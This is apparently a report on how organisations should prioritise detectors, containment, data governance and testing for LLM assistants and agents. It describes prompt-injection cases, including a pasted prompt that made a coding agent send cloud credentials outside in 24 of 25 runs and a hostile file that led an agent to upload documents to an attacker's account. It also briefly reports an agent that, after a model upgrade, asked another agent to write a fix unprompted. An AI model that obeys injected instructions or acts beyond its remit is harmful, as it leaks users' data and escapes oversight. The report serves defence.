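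Perhaps the most harmful conflict between controls arises when a company loosens permissions because its detector scores well. With no detector and a 5% chance that each attack reaches its target, 100 attempts produce five successes. If the company adds a detector that stops 90% of attacks, but then lets the assistant email any address and so raises the chance to 50% for attacks the detector misses, five still succeed. If an attacker then adapts and detection falls to 10%, 45 succeed, nine times as many as before the company bought the detector.

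## What incident records and official guidance say about priorities

To estimate its losses from attacks, a company needs to know how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Public incident records contain neither figure. They count flaws and failures that somebody noticed, reported and categorised, and each of those steps affects which risk looks largest.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, 6,639 of them (about 86%) had enough detail for OWASP's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for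 one-quarter.

| Risk | What it means | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Someone tampers with a model, dataset or component that the application uses | 3 | 4 |
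| Data and model poisoning | Someone plants harmful material in the data | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or makes the service unavailable | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Users discover the system prompt or other hidden text | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the document store leak or corrupt data | 8 | 9 |
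| Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Infosecurity Magazine reports that sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and in the incidents. In OWASP's September announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which backs the project, says that the two matched most clearly on excessive agency. They differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

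The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not override hundreds of practitioners. The data's one-quarter weight is still enough to move an entry when the two sources differ widely, and misinformation rose two places.

A weighted average of the two rankings probably wouldn't have kept prompt injection at the top. If it came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents, its weighted rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second on both would score 2 and rank above it. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a web security vendor, says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the missing incidents. The case for ranking it first therefore depends largely on whether that explanation is right.

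The word "incident" also covers more than attacks. An entry in a vulnerability database describes a flaw that attackers may never have exploited. EchoLeak has an entry, although there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. But if a hostile PDF made the sales assistant leak a customer's records, the leak would probably not appear in the public databases, because they mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use.

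### Why the records contain so few prompt injections

OWASP's explanation is that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible for companies with strong defences, because the newest models resist most known attacks and even a mediocre detector stops simple attacks.

This explanation is less convincing for everyone else. In IBM's 2026 survey of organisations that had suffered a data breach, only 40% used access controls on their AI models and data, and 25% did adversarial testing. Adaptive attackers also got past most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The explanation is hard to disprove from incident counts because a large number of injections would also have justified ranking injection first. Invicti treats the low count as a sign that defences are working, but the evidence is not strong enough to support that conclusion.

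An incident count doesn't show how well a defence works unless the number of attempts is also known. If two companies each record five successful injections, but one faced 1,000 attempts and the other faced ten, the first has a much stronger defence.

Under-reporting could also keep the count low. Victims of an indirect injection may not notice it, because the answer can look normal. Companies that do notice an attack often have no duty to publish it. The EU's newest reporting duty began in September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act. As Constantin describes it, the duty is aimed at companies that sell digital products, so it probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that a company built for its own staff.

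**Misclassification** has the most direct evidence. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws, from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each advisory records the underlying coding mistake but has no field to show whether an LLM was involved. For example, the advisory for the spacy-llm package lists the flaw as code injection, a category much older than LLMs, although an attacker could exploit it through prompt templates.

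Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using OWASP's 2025 categories and allowing more than one label each. Prompt injection applied to 18, behind supply chain with 44 and excessive agency with 20. Of those 18, ten were also labelled excessive agency and ten improper output handling, with seven labelled both. So at least 13 also had a label for a later step in the same attack. In one case, the attacker's text influenced a tool call, nothing checked the model's output, and the software ran the command. If a classifier could give each record only one label and chose the later step, the prompt injection count would fall from 18 to five or fewer.

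The sample covers only open-source packages, which may help explain why supply chain ranked first. It includes no misinformation cases, while misinformation ranks near the top in OWASP's incidents. Many of OWASP's misinformation cases probably came from the AI-harm database. If so, OWASP's ranking depends partly on how many records it took from each source.

Attackers may have little need for prompt injection because easier routes are available. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of breaches targeting AI were compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM's report, quoted in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), refers to "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication". The attackers in the Talos logs also used simple methods, mostly claiming to have permission.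 If this explanation is right, injections could become more common as companies close the easier routes.

It may also be too early to expect many incidents. David C notes that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but that attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. He fears that as companies build LLMs into most of their applications, prompt injection will follow the same course.

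Several of these explanations could be true together, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Many attempts but few successes, with more successes at poorly defended companies | Attempts and successes at many companies, with a record of each one's controls |
| Under-reporting | Old logs contain successful injections that nobody reported | A search of the logs of randomly chosen companies |
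| Misclassification | The count rises when people relabel the records | A random sample of OWASP's records, labelled by hand with several labels allowed |
| Easier routes | Few attempts, even against undefended assistants | Decoy assistants that record every attack on them |
| Too early | Attempts per assistant rise as companies connect more tools and data | The same measurements repeated over several years |

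Decoys would probably be the most useful place to start. If attackers ignored an undefended decoy that looked like a real sales assistant, strong defence would be a poor explanation for the low incident count. If they attacked it constantly, the easier routes would matter less than they seem to. Decoys would still miss attackers who target a particular company.

### What IBM's breach survey can show

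The 2026 edition of IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, another often-quoted source, covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. About 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Of those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The equivalent figures from IBM (2025) were 13% and 97%, but the survey uses a different sample each year, so the change doesn't show that any particular company improved.

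The 92% sounds like strong evidence for access control. However, it means little without the share of unbreached companies that also lack the controls. Suppose 10,000 companies use AI, 100 of them have an AI breach, and 92 of those 100 lacked access controls. The breach rates then depend on the other 9,900 companies:

| Unbreached companies that lack controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
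|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.16% |
| 92% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 97% | 0.95% | 2.6% |

The 92% is the same in every row. In the first row, companies without controls have about 11 times as many breaches. In the second, the controls make no difference. In the third, companies with controls do worse, perhaps because they have more data worth stealing.

IBM's figures allow a partial comparison, in which 92% of the organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls, compared with just over half of the rest. About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI incident, and about ten of those had proper controls. Across the whole sample, 40%, or about 241 organisations, used access controls on AI models and data. That leaves about 231 with controls among the 476 that had no AI incident.

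This is some evidence in favour of access control, and better than the 92% alone. But the survey includes only organisations that had a breach, so the comparison group had suffered breaches of other kinds. The two groups may also have applied different standards. An organisation that has just had an AI breach is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", while another with the same controls may count itself among the 40%. Another bias could make the controls look less useful than they are, because an organisation that hardly uses AI has little reason to install AI access controls and few AI systems to attack.

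Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) lists more general limits. The sample is not statistical, the researchers think it over-represents organisations with mature security programmes, and organisations report their own failures. IBM also sells some of the products the findings favour.

The cost figures also have limitations. IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised applications and plug-ins. Injections could be rare but expensive, although the prompt injection average is based on at most 34 cases if no type of incident affected more than 27% of the roughly 126 organisations. The survey also estimates costs instead of taking them from financial records. It associates identity and access management with breaches that cost about $226,000 less, but organisations with good access management may have cheaper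 breaches because they are well run in other ways.

For data governance, the most useful figures concern shadow AI. Emerging Europe reports that 43% of the organisations had a security incident involving unapproved AI tools, up from 20% in the previous year's sample. About half of those incidents led to data loss or compromise. Unapproved tools featured in incidents about twice as often as the organisations' AI models and applications did. Only 29% of organisations regularly checked for unapproved tools, and the figures don't show how well those checks work.

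### What official guidance puts first

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the clearest order of priorities. In its guidance, David C puts deterministic safeguards ahead of attempts to keep malicious text out. Techniques that make prompt injection harder, such as marking untrusted text, come later in his list, followed by monitoring. He is wary of filters that block known bad phrases and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

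OWASP similarly advises developers to build the system so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks", in words that Invicti quotes. To limit excessive agency, this means giving an agent fewer tools, tools that do less, and narrower permissions. OWASP ranks prompt injection first but doesn't recommend starting with a prompt injection detector.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He expects companies to respond to OWASP's advice by adding more approval steps and policy checks, although nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when it differs on every run. He prefers systems that notice failures quickly and adapt. That could suit a coding agent whose changes are easy to undo, but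 it suits the sales assistant less well because a customer's records can't be recalled once they have been emailed.

Standards bodies cover more topics but give less guidance on priorities. David C aligns his advice with TS 104 223, a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from staff awareness and secure design through testing and monitoring to the disposal of old data and models. They follow the stages of a system's life, so their order doesn't show which matters most.

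NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile, is broader still. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Only the first is mainly about protecting something like the sales assistant. The profile adds advice about AI to each outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as managing who has access or noticing unusual activity. It also proposes a priority level for each outcome in each of the three areas, but many outcomes have the same level, so a company would still have to choose among them.

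Those levels may change. NIST released the profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and was still working through more than 1,400 comments in April 2026, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, also mentions a separate NIST project to adapt its detailed catalogue of security controls to AI systems. That catalogue may be more useful than the profile to a team that has to configure permissions and logs.

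The NCSC and OWASP share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. David C cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection, and OWASP matches its risks to NIST's frameworks. Bodies that rely on the same research and consult the same experts can make the same mistake. The technical case for rules outside the model is a better reason to follow their advice than their agreement is.

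### What is law and what is advice

Only one of these provisions, Article 15 of the EU AI Act, is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Hidden text that changes a system's output seems to fit this description, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. Whoever builds the system can choose between detectors, permissions and other measures.

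Article 15 doesn't apply yet. Emerging Europe explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The sales assistant probably falls under neither annex, but the recruitment software in David C's example, which a job applicant attacks through a CV, would probably fall under Annex III.

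| Source | Status | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 | Advice | Limiting what a fooled model can do |
| NCSC (David C) | Advice | Deterministic safeguards, ahead of filters |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | No single control |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, and still under revision in April 2026 | Priority levels shared by many outcomes |
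| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No single control |

Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the framework on which NIST's profile is based as voluntary too. A customer can still make any of these documents binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

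Some legal duties already apply to systems that aren't high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with AI, but this doesn't prevent jailbreaks. European data protection law matters more for the sales assistant because it requires a company to secure personal data appropriately and to use no more of it than a task needs. If the assistant handles customers' personal details, narrow permissions and short customer records help the company meet those duties, even if no one ever attacks the assistant.

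## Choosing what to build first

Practitioners disagree about what to build first. Some put containment first, which limits what a fooled model can reach and do, while others would start with a detector, at least in some deployments. Most official guidance favours containment, but a company can't use that guidance to work out how much containment would be worth in a particular deployment.

### The case for containment first

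Adaptive attackers got past most published detectors, but a mail tool that accepts only known addresses rejects all others, even when the attack is new. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* advises developers to contain the agent first and steer the model's behaviour second. Anthropic also builds detectors, which gives this advice some credibility.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outside address or denying the agent access to the credentials would have stopped the theft.

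Containment can fail too. Anthropic's Cowork agent could connect only to approved sites, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could make the agent upload a user's documents to that service under an attacker's account. The filter checked the destination but not whose account the request used. Anthropic found that standard isolation software held up across its products and that the failures were in parts it had written itself.

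### The case for detection first

Permissions can't stop a model from writing harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the model's training doesn't stop it either, a detector is one of the few controls left.

The other argument is that a company can install a detector in days, but may need years to correct the permissions on its old folders. Anthropic accepts that the model and its classifiers have to provide more of the protection where containment isn't available. One of its classifiers controls which of Claude Code's commands can run without asking the user. It stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Users had been approving roughly 93% of permission requests, so a classifier that misses about 17% of unwanted actions could well be an improvement on asking them every time.

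Quick installation is a better reason to build a detector first when the threat is hostile documents than when it is overshared files, which a jailbreak detector isn't designed to flag. Hiding the worst of the overshared folders from the assistant takes about as long as installing a detector, and it stops the assistant from exposing their contents.

The two positions mostly apply to different deployments. Containment should usually come first when ordinary software could block the harm without knowing what the attacker wrote, and detection when the harm is the model's output text itself.

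### One decision for the sales assistant

Suppose the company with the sales assistant can buy a detector or restrict the assistant's tools. All the inputs here are illustrative:

- Attackers make 40 attempts a year.
- Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of reaching the data or action it needs.
- Each success costs $50,000.
- A detector costs $100,000 for the year.
- Tool restrictions cost $200,000 for the year and cut the chance of reach to 0.05.

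Without either control, the expected loss is 40 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $1 million a year. The detector's value depends on whether it stops 80% of attacks, as it might in a vendor's test, or 20%, as it might against attackers who adapt.

| What the company buys | Loss that remains | Loss prevented | Cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that stops 80% | $200,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
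| Detector that stops 20% | $800,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tool restrictions | $100,000 | $900,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Both, with 80% detection | $20,000 | $980,000 | $300,000 | $680,000 |
| Both, with 20% detection | $80,000 | $920,000 | $300,000 | $620,000 |

If the detector stops 80% of attacks, the two controls have the same net saving. The detector prevents more loss per dollar spent, $8 compared with $4.50, so it is the better choice for a company with only $100,000. If the detector stops only 20% of attacks, its net saving falls to $100,000, while that of the restrictions remains $700,000. A company that can afford either control but doubts that its detector would keep stopping 80% of attacks should choose the restrictions.

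**Adding the detector as a second control** would cost more than it saves if it stops 80% of attacks. The restrictions already in place leave $100,000 of expected loss. The detector would prevent $80,000 of that and cost $100,000. At that detection rate, it would pay for itself only if each successful attack cost more than $62,500. If it stopped just 20% of attacks, the threshold would be $250,000.

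The order of purchase matters here. Suppose the company buys the detector first and then finds that it stops only 20% of attacks. Even at $50,000 per loss, the restrictions would prevent another $720,000 in losses for $200,000, so they would be well worth adding.

Paying for a test makes sense only if the result could change what the company does. Suppose the company thinks detection rates of 80% and 20% are equally likely, and a tester offers to find out which is right. At the prices above, the restrictions are at least as good as detection at either rate, so the result wouldn't help the company choose.

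If the restrictions cost $400,000, their net saving would fall to $500,000. The detector's net saving would be $700,000 or $100,000, an average of $400,000, so without a test the company would choose the restrictions. With a perfect test, it would choose the detector after a good result and the restrictions after a bad one. Its average saving would then be $600,000, so the test would be worth up to $100,000, though a real test would be worth less because it can give wrong results.

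An assumed-compromise test could change the original decision. If it showed that the restrictions cut the chance of reach only to 0.25, their net saving would be $300,000, and a detector that stopped 80% would be the better choice. The company would also learn from the test which rules to fix.

Working backwards from the cost to a break-even rate avoids some of the guessing. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM use in security operations, uses a breach cost of $10.22 million and calculates that an accurate model rented from a provider breaks even at about one breach every seven years. The sales company can do a similar calculation. Each attempt costs it an expected $25,000 without controls and $2,500 with restrictions, so the restrictions pay for themselves at about nine attempts a year. The company can justify them without knowing that the true number is 40, as long as it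 knows the number is probably more than nine.

Delay can reverse the result. If the restrictions took nine months to build while the assistant stayed in use, they would prevent only $225,000 of loss in the first year, for a net saving of $25,000. A detector installed on the first day would save $700,000 at 80% detection, and $100,000 even at 20%. This strongly favours installing a detector first when permissions are in a bad state. But some restrictions are quick to put in place. In an afternoon, the company could turn off the assistant's ability to send email and let representatives send the drafts themselves.

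### The order for four deployments

The table ranks the controls by how much of the early effort each should get. All four deployments need some of each.

| Deployment | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with no private data | Detection | Adversarial testing | Access control | Data governance |
| Internal document assistant | Data governance | Access control | Adversarial testing | Detection |
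| Agent that reads outside email and can act | Access control | Adversarial testing | Data governance | Detection |
| Service with dangerous specialist knowledge | Detection | Adversarial testing | Access control | Data governance |

**The public chatbot** can do little except write text, so most of the effort should go into what it writes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give this deployment a medium priority and suggest starting with abuse monitoring, better-judged refusals, rate limits and safety filters. Testing comes next because the company needs to know how often the detector blocks innocent customers as well as how many attacks it catches. Access control here mostly means limiting use, with caps on tokens and spending so that nobody can run up the company's bill with very long prompts. Data governance comes last only if the chatbot has no private data, which someone should confirm by checking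 the system prompt and the logs.

**The internal document assistant** is most likely to cause harm through overshared files, so the company should first hide the most sensitive ones and then correct the permissions on the rest. Access control comes second because the assistant must apply those permissions for each user. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend checking permissions before the search rather than after, so that a forbidden document can't influence which results a user gets. Testers can then search as each kind of employee. Detection becomes a higher priority if the assistant also reads documents from outsiders.

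**The email agent** is the case best suited to containment because it handles hostile text, has access to private data and can act. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends letting such an agent draft external email but not send it without human review. Clinton calls a list of approved outside destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. The Cowork incident shows that the list should also specify which accounts and functions the agent can use at each destination.

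Testing comes second for the email agent because a mistake in a permission rule can otherwise go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Data governance comes next because it reduces the data a successful attacker can take. A detector still helps by stopping simple attacks and showing the company who is attempting them, but the agent's security shouldn't depend on it.

**The specialist service** might help professional biologists or security researchers with work that could also do great harm. An answer can't be taken back, so a detector has to monitor the exchange and stop a dangerous reply before the user has received enough of it to use. Adaptive testing is nearly as urgent, because few other controls would prevent harm if the detector failed.

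Access control for this service means limiting who can use it. Verifying customers reduces the number of attackers and makes it harder for a banned user to return. The nearest case in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's list is a penetration-testing assistant, for which they suggest starting with role-based access, audit logs, policy checks and a controlled environment for tools. If the service has only a few dozen professional customers, verifying them could reasonably come before building the detector. Data governance should also come earlier if the dangerous knowledge is in a document store, because the provider can remove documents or restrict them to particular customers.

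### A plan for an organisation with all four

An organisation that runs all four deployments should share controls between them rather than build sixteen separate ones. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* reports that a separate set of controls for every AI application isn't sustainable, a conclusion from research based on interviews with 48 leaders at 28 organisations. One approach it describes uses shared platforms for data, models and agents, each with its own checks. The document assistant and the email agent could then use the same permission checks, and all four deployments could send their logs to the same place.

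Shared controls are most useful where many attacks have to pass through the same point. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models attacks on a healthcare assistant as trees. Each path through a tree runs from what an attacker needs beforehand, such as a stolen login, through the attack itself to the harm. Many different attacks shared a few main paths and choke points. In the sales company, the software that runs tool calls is a choke point, because every injected instruction that needs a tool has to pass through it.

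The organisation could work in four stages. The times are rough and depend on its size.

1. **Find and limit what already exists (first month).** The security team lists every AI application, its owner, its data and its tools. Clinton asks four questions about each agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether anyone could see what it did. The answers show which applications need attention first. Meanwhile the organisation makes the quick changes, such as limiting the email agent to drafts, hiding sensitive folders and capping the chatbot's spending. The specialist service stays closed to the public.
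2. **Build the first control for each deployment (months two to four).** The chatbot and the specialist service get detectors, but not necessarily the same one, since the harms differ. The email agent gets narrow tools and approved destinations. The data owners start on the folders that the most people can open.
3. **Test the finished systems (month five).** Testers attack each application with its real settings and retest whatever the developers fix. The response team practises shutting down an agent.
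4. **Launch to a small group, then expand.** Perhaps 20 representatives use the email agent for a month before the rest of the team gets it. If a forbidden action succeeds, the agent goes back to drafting only.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, also recommends launching in phases. It advises organisations to expand an agent's access in steps and remove it after failures.

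Each control needs an owner who can change it:

| Control | Owner | What must exist before launch | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Security operations | A threshold set on the organisation's own traffic, and staff to handle alerts | Share of new attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate |
| Access control | The application's developers, with the identity team | A list of allowed tools, each user's own permissions, and a working off switch | Forbidden tool calls that succeed in testing, with a target of zero |
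| Data governance | The owner of each data source | A named owner for every source, with the most sensitive files hidden or corrected | Sensitive files that a test user can retrieve without needing them |
| Adversarial testing | A team that didn't build the application | Results for the exact version that will launch | Share of serious findings fixed and retested, and the days this took |

A business owner, such as the head of sales, should be responsible for the whole application and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, within limits set by senior management. Clinton says that only people with the authority to accept a risk should do so, and a developer with a deadline usually doesn't have that authority.

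The number of attacks blocked is a poor measure of progress because it rises when more people attack and when a detector raises more false alarms. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest measuring the whole system, including how often it takes unsafe actions, how long the organisation takes to notice them, and whether it can undo the damage. Response time matters a great deal with agents because an agent can do a lot of harm in an hour. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

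The shutdown drill should cover both ending an agent's task and cancelling its credentials. OpenAI warns that ending the task may leave the credentials working elsewhere, and that cancelling them may not stop work already under way. The team should also practise removing one risky tool without turning off the whole agent.

The organisation should go back to stage three when it changes the model, even if nothing else changes. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigated outages and wrote reports. After the company gave it a newer model, with the same tools and instructions as before, the agent found the cause of an outage and, with no person present, asked another agent to write a fix. The limits held because a person still had to review the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that companies should set limits according to what an agent can reach, not what they think the current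 model can do.

### When to refuse a use

David C advises reconsidering the use of an LLM when the remaining risk is intolerable. A reasonable way to apply this advice is to ask what would happen if an attack succeeded tomorrow. The organisation should refuse a use if it couldn't tolerate or undo the result and has only a detector or a tired reviewer to prevent it.

OpenAI suggests describing that result, for an agent, as the most serious thing the agent could complete before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For an email agent that only writes drafts, this is a misleading draft, but if the agent can send email freely, it could be a message containing every price list the agent can open.

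The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the sales assistant, because it opens customer records. They also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. For instance, the company could produce routine quotes with a form that looks up the discount and fills in a template, without an LLM.

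Clinton warns that refusing has its own risks, because employees may instead use an unapproved agent that the company can neither monitor nor turn off. He works for a company that sells agents, but the problem seems real given IBM's figures on unapproved AI tools. He recommends looking for conditions that would make a use acceptable. The company can often refuse one permission and keep the rest of the application. For example, it can follow Meta's Rule of Two by restricting who an email agent can send messages to.

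The specialist service has fewer middle options. If testers find a reliable way to get instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, no tool restriction will reduce the harm. The provider can then limit the service to verified customers, remove the dangerous ability or keep the service closed. A decision to keep it closed may be temporary. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too risky to release in April 2026, but expected broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as safeguards improved and organisations fixed weaknesses in their systems.

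### Where the arithmetic misleads

An expected loss is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose the specialist service has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, half that of the unprotected sales assistant. A company with $100 million in reserves could survive many bad years with the sales assistant, but a single $500 million loss would ruin it. The company should decide on the largest single loss it can accept before comparing averages. That limit still leaves out the harm to people outside the company, who would suffer most from a weapon and never agreed to the risk.

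Guessed inputs can also produce almost any answer. If the sales company estimates 10 to 160 attempts a year, with each successful one costing $10,000 to $200,000, its expected loss without controls is anywhere from $50,000 to $16 million. Neither control is worth its price at the bottom of that range, but both are at the top. The company should repeat the calculation with low and high values for each input, then do more research on any guess where a reasonable change reverses the choice.

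The $50,000 is also an average. Nineteen successful attacks that cost $10,000 each and one that costs $810,000 have the same average as twenty that cost $50,000 each. Narrow permissions limit how many records the assistant can open, so they may prevent the $810,000 loss even if they don't make small leaks rarer. The calculation omits this benefit unless the company estimates large and small losses separately.

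The prices in the example also leave out the effect on ordinary work. If tool restrictions slowed each of 200 representatives by five minutes a day over 220 working days, the lost time, at $40 an hour, would add about $147,000 a year to the cost of the restrictions. That would cut their net saving to $553,000 and make a detector that really stopped 80% of attacks the better choice, if its false alarms wasted less time. A small trial can measure the time lost to each control before the company commits to either.
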